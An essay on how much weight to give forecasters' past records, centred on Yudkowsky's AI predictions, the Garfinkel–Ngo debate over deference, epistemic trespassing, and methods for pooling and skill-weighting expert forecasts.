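People on both sides of a debate can cite the same old forecast. In 1999, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. One commenter quoted this as an obvious failure. Another thought the AI date was impressive, because nearly everyone else in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. By Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, a forecast made 21 years ahead can miss by about six years and still count as accurate, so the margin for the AI date runs out in 2026 or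 2027, while the margin for the war ran out around 2020.

### Original ideas and reliable probabilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel's conclusion was plainly false. He called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. In his view, people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims, and anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less useful for choosing an exact probability.

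In reply, Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker but said this was a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He thought they did not. He argued that by 2022 effective altruists already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

Someone can be a poor forecaster and still have ideas worth investigating. Suppose a person proposes ten ideas that everybody else ignores, gives each a 90% chance of being right, and is right about one. Their Brier score is 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. But if the one correct idea is important enough, a listener should still have investigated all ten and ignored the 90% estimates.

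Ngo instead proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence first, and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight. In his hypothetical example, Yudkowsky gives the main claims behind his research a 90% chance of being true, and all other AI safety researchers give them 10%. Ngo halved Yudkowsky's 90% to 45% and gave that estimate 30% of the weight. The table compares this with treating Yudkowsky as one of ten equally weighted researchers.

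| Yudkowsky's share of the weight | Using his 90% as stated | Using 45% instead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 34% | 20.5% |

Tripling Yudkowsky's weight adds 16 percentage points if the listener uses his own number, but only seven after the correction. Correcting the overconfidence therefore makes it less important to settle how much weight he deserves. (Halving is a crude correction, since it would also turn a cautious 10% into 5%.)

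Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that some decisions depend heavily on the exact probability. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one future out of 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in one out of two if the chance is 50%. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure secondhand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was nearer 95%, but even that would leave only one future in 20. Ngo preferred to give each school of thought a share of the money and effort instead of averaging their probabilities. Shah pointed out that raising a school's share from 10% to 20% would still double its resources.

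Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either defended his main conclusion more fully or presented the post as some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's estimates. That seems right. The old forecasts are a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but we can't use them to judge whether his corrected view deserves more weight than other researchers' views, because nobody has scored those researchers in the same way.

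### What Matthews missed in 2015

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism in 2015 and worried that talk about AI was distracting the movement from global poverty. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls that worry a mistake. Three people he met at the conference illustrate why. Chris Olah later helped found Anthropic and the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Amanda Askell became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety organization Redwood Research.

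Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, universities, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They were not, and he now thinks they were worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had believed. He now trusts the people who worried about AI early much more, and says some of them are also good at short-term forecasts. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews says that investment is on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

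This record is about AI itself, so it is more relevant than anyone's predictions about crypto, whose accuracy might not carry over to AI. But it mostly supports the claims that AI would be important and would improve quickly. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, on which, as Matthews notes, the same people disagree. The spending figures can also improve the group's record while counting against the basement scenario of Yudkowsky, its best-known member.

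Matthews chose his examples from memory, and people who later became prominent are easier to remember. He also works for a funder of AI safety research. He acknowledges one counterexample, the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts whose speculation about the future was often badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had their 1998 exchange on the Extropians' mailing list, so whether "these people" were right depends partly on who counts as part of the group.

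The change in Matthews's views is modest. He would once have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth outright. He is still extremely skeptical of it, but is now willing to hear the argument. This is close to what Ngo recommended, because the record affects which ideas Matthews will consider more than the final probability he gives them.

### Can the argument replace the record?

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), written long before anyone disputed his own record, Yudkowsky argued that a speaker's credentials stop mattering once we fully know their reasons. He compared this to a slippery sidewalk. Suppose a sprinkler runs during 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on. If we know only that it is night, we should think there is a 9% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If we know that the sprinkler is on, we should think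 the chance is 90%, whether or not it is night.

Authority works like the night in this example. An expert's belief is evidence for a claim because good arguments probably persuaded the expert. If we can inspect those arguments directly, then

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

On this view, someone who has read and understood Yudkowsky's case for AI risk can ignore his record on nanotechnology, because the quality of the case doesn't depend on who made it.

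In his essay, Yudkowsky limits how far arguments can replace authority. Listeners who don't know enough to follow the technical steps may be impressed by an argument but can't judge it. An expert is also more likely to know about evidence against the claim, so some reliance on authority always remains. The first commenter under the essay adds that speakers rarely give their full reasons, even to audiences who could follow them. In another comment, Yudkowsky names global warming as a subject on which people who try to check the evidence will do even worse than people who try to choose the right authority, because there are so many observations to consider.

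AI raises the same difficulty for most listeners. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander goes further and suggests that people who can't reliably spot a bad argument are often wise not to act on a convincing one. He writes that only very smart people avoid being "talked into enough terrible arguments" to learn this caution.

Suppose a specialist finds the case for a claim convincing 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A specialist who was 50% confident in the claim and finds the case convincing should become 90% confident. Skilled writers can make almost anything sound plausible to an outsider, who might find the case convincing 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. An outsider who was 50% confident should then move only to 53%. In the earlier example, a dismissal from someone with four correct dismissals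 moved a listener from 50% to 42%. An outsider can therefore learn more from even a weak record than from a persuasive essay, though a specialist would learn almost nothing from the record.

Most readers fall between these two cases, and they can check some parts of an argument better than others. A reader who can't judge whether an AI would seek power can still notice that a forecast depends on electricity supply and look up how fast power plants are being built. The record should count most for the steps the reader can't check.

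### Experts outside their field

People with impressive credentials in one field often comment on another. Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. His paper *Epistemic Trespassing* argues that we should doubt their reliability there. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, by Ballantyne and Dunning, describes how Pauling championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them.

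Pauling's case shows that a brilliant scientist can be badly wrong in another field, but not that this usually happens, because people tell the story for the contrast between his brilliance and his error. In Tetlock's research, experts forecasting outside their specialties did about as well, on average, as specialists. If the same is true of technology, a physicist is not necessarily worse at forecasting AI than an AI researcher, but a Nobel Prize in physics would be a poor reason to expect the physicist to be better.

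The boundaries of AI as a field are also unclear. Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to define where a field of expertise begins and ends. An engineer who builds language models is an expert on how they work, but if that engineer predicts mass unemployment, a labor economist could reasonably call it trespassing. The economist would be trespassing too if they predicted what the next model will be able to do.

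Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they add that a justified outsider must know when and to whom to defer. A crypto critic's experience applies to AI companies' accounts. A critic who writes about those accounts and asks engineers about the models would meet this standard much better than one who judges both alone.

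### Trusting the people we agree with

Listeners may misjudge a person's competence even with a clear record in front of them. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, asked Americans to sort colored shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule separated the two, so nobody could learn the task. Before choosing whose advice to ask for, participants saw how four other "people", actually computer programs, answered both the shape questions and political ones. Two of these advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. In each pair, one adviser was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, no better than chance.

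| Adviser | Share of choices | Rated competence at shapes (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, accurate | 33% | 75 |
| Agrees on politics, at chance | 30% | 69 |
| Disagrees on politics, accurate | 24% | 63 |
| Disagrees on politics, at chance | 13% | 56 |

Participants expected a bonus for good performance, yet they sought advice about shapes more often from a guesser who shared their political views than from an accurate adviser who didn't. They also rated the guesser as more competent with shapes, although they had seen how often each adviser was right. Marks and colleagues found the same pattern in a second sample.

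The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Of the 154 people who began, only the 97 who could reliably say which advisers were similar to them went on to choose advice, so the results leave out people who paid less attention to similarity. The experiment also tested political agreement rather than old technology forecasts. Still, the same mistake could arise with AI. A reader who shares a critic's dislike of Silicon Valley may overrate the critic's record on crypto, and a reader who admires entrepreneurs may overrate a booster's. Readers can limit this by deciding how much weight each person's record deserves before finding out what the person predicts about AI.

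### Pooling four forecasts

A simple way to combine several forecasts is to start with equal weights, adjust them for expected skill, correct any known lean separately, and then take the weighted average. The following example uses invented numbers.

Four people estimate the chance that a leading AI company will fail to pay its debts by the end of 2028. The first is a skeptic who scored two standard deviations above average on four predictions about crypto. The second is a generalist who scored equally well on a hundred political questions. The third is an AI researcher with no scored record, and the fourth is a booster who scored two standard deviations below average on four predictions about self-driving cars.

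The earlier shrinkage formula turns these records into expected skill on the new subject. We then multiply a forecaster's weight by 1.5 for each standard deviation of expected skill:

weight = 1.5^(expected skill)

This adjustment would be right if the forecasters' errors were independent and each additional standard deviation of skill reduced a person's typical error by about 18%.

Suppose the skeptic's past odds of failure were four times too high and the booster's were four times too low. These estimates come from only a few predictions about other technologies, so we should apply only part of the correction, say a factor of two. The skeptic's odds of failure then drop from 4:1 to 2:1, and the booster's rise from 1:19 to 2:19.

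| Forecaster | Stated chance | Expected skill | Share of the weight | Chance after correcting the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 80% | 0.33 | 26% | 67% |
| Generalist | 25% | 0.73 | 31% | 25% |
| AI researcher | 20% | 0 | 23% | 20% |
| Booster | 5% | −0.33 | 20% | 10% |

The weighted average is

0.26 × 67 + 0.31 × 25 + 0.23 × 20 + 0.20 × 10 ≈ 32%

A plain average of the four original forecasts is 32.5%. Weighting them by skill alone raises it to 34%, and correcting for lean lowers it again. A listener who followed the skeptic because of the skeptic's crypto predictions would have said 80%.

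This result does not depend much on the choice of 1.5. If each standard deviation tripled the weight instead, the pooled estimate would be 33%. The shared-factor test also makes little difference here. If the crypto calls depended on investors' enthusiasm in much the same way as this forecast does, we might raise the correlation between the two subjects from 0.4 to 0.75, and the estimate would be about 33%.

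A long record in the right field can matter much more. If the skeptic had earned the same score on a hundred questions about AI companies, the pooled estimate would rise to 38%, or to 51% if each standard deviation tripled the weight.

Correcting for lean is the riskiest step. The boosters in the earlier comparison did better on AI than on their previous subjects, so fully correcting their AI forecasts for past optimism would have made those forecasts worse. Overconfident forecasters are too extreme in both directions, so we should instead correct for overconfidence by moving their numbers toward the base rate.

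Opinions that aren't independent should count for less here too. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested counting Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as further support for Yudkowsky because Soares had reached a similar estimate. Another replied that someone who disagreed was unlikely to become MIRI's director. If the two men's errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would count as about 1.1 independent forecasters.

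### Testing the experts first

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that measures experts' skill directly, using test questions from their own field whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method weights each expert by combining a score for calibration with a score for narrow ranges.

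Such a test can reveal overconfidence with far fewer than the usual hundred or so questions. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about one answer, and would miss five or more less than 0.2% of the time. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that less than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analyzed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions, about 12 per study. They weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of each study's questions and tested the weights on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They also shuffled answers among the experts in each panel to see how much experts would differ by luck alone. The real experts differed far more than the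 shuffled ones, so some were consistently better than others.

But much of the benefit came from asking for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, while the average of their middle estimates was 533. Combining their full ranges gave a middle estimate close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging the middle estimates produced errors about 1.46 times as large as combining the ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. The weights therefore reduced the typical error by only about 12%. The true reduction may be smaller, because this comparison seems to have used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

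Cooke's method often gives all the weight to the best expert, whereas the pooled example kept the four weights close together. The difference is reasonable because Cooke's experts all answer the same questions, in the same field as the forecast that matters. Commentators on AI chose which predictions to make, and many of those were about other technologies.

An organizer of a debate about AI could borrow this approach by asking every participant for ranges on the same dozen quantities, such as a company's revenue next quarter or the best benchmark score in six months. The results would help us weigh the participants' other forecasts about revenue and benchmarks, but would be much less useful for weighing Yudkowsky's estimate of extinction risk against Garfinkel's. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no connection with people's estimates of long-run risk, and we can't test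 forecasters on past human extinctions because there have been none.
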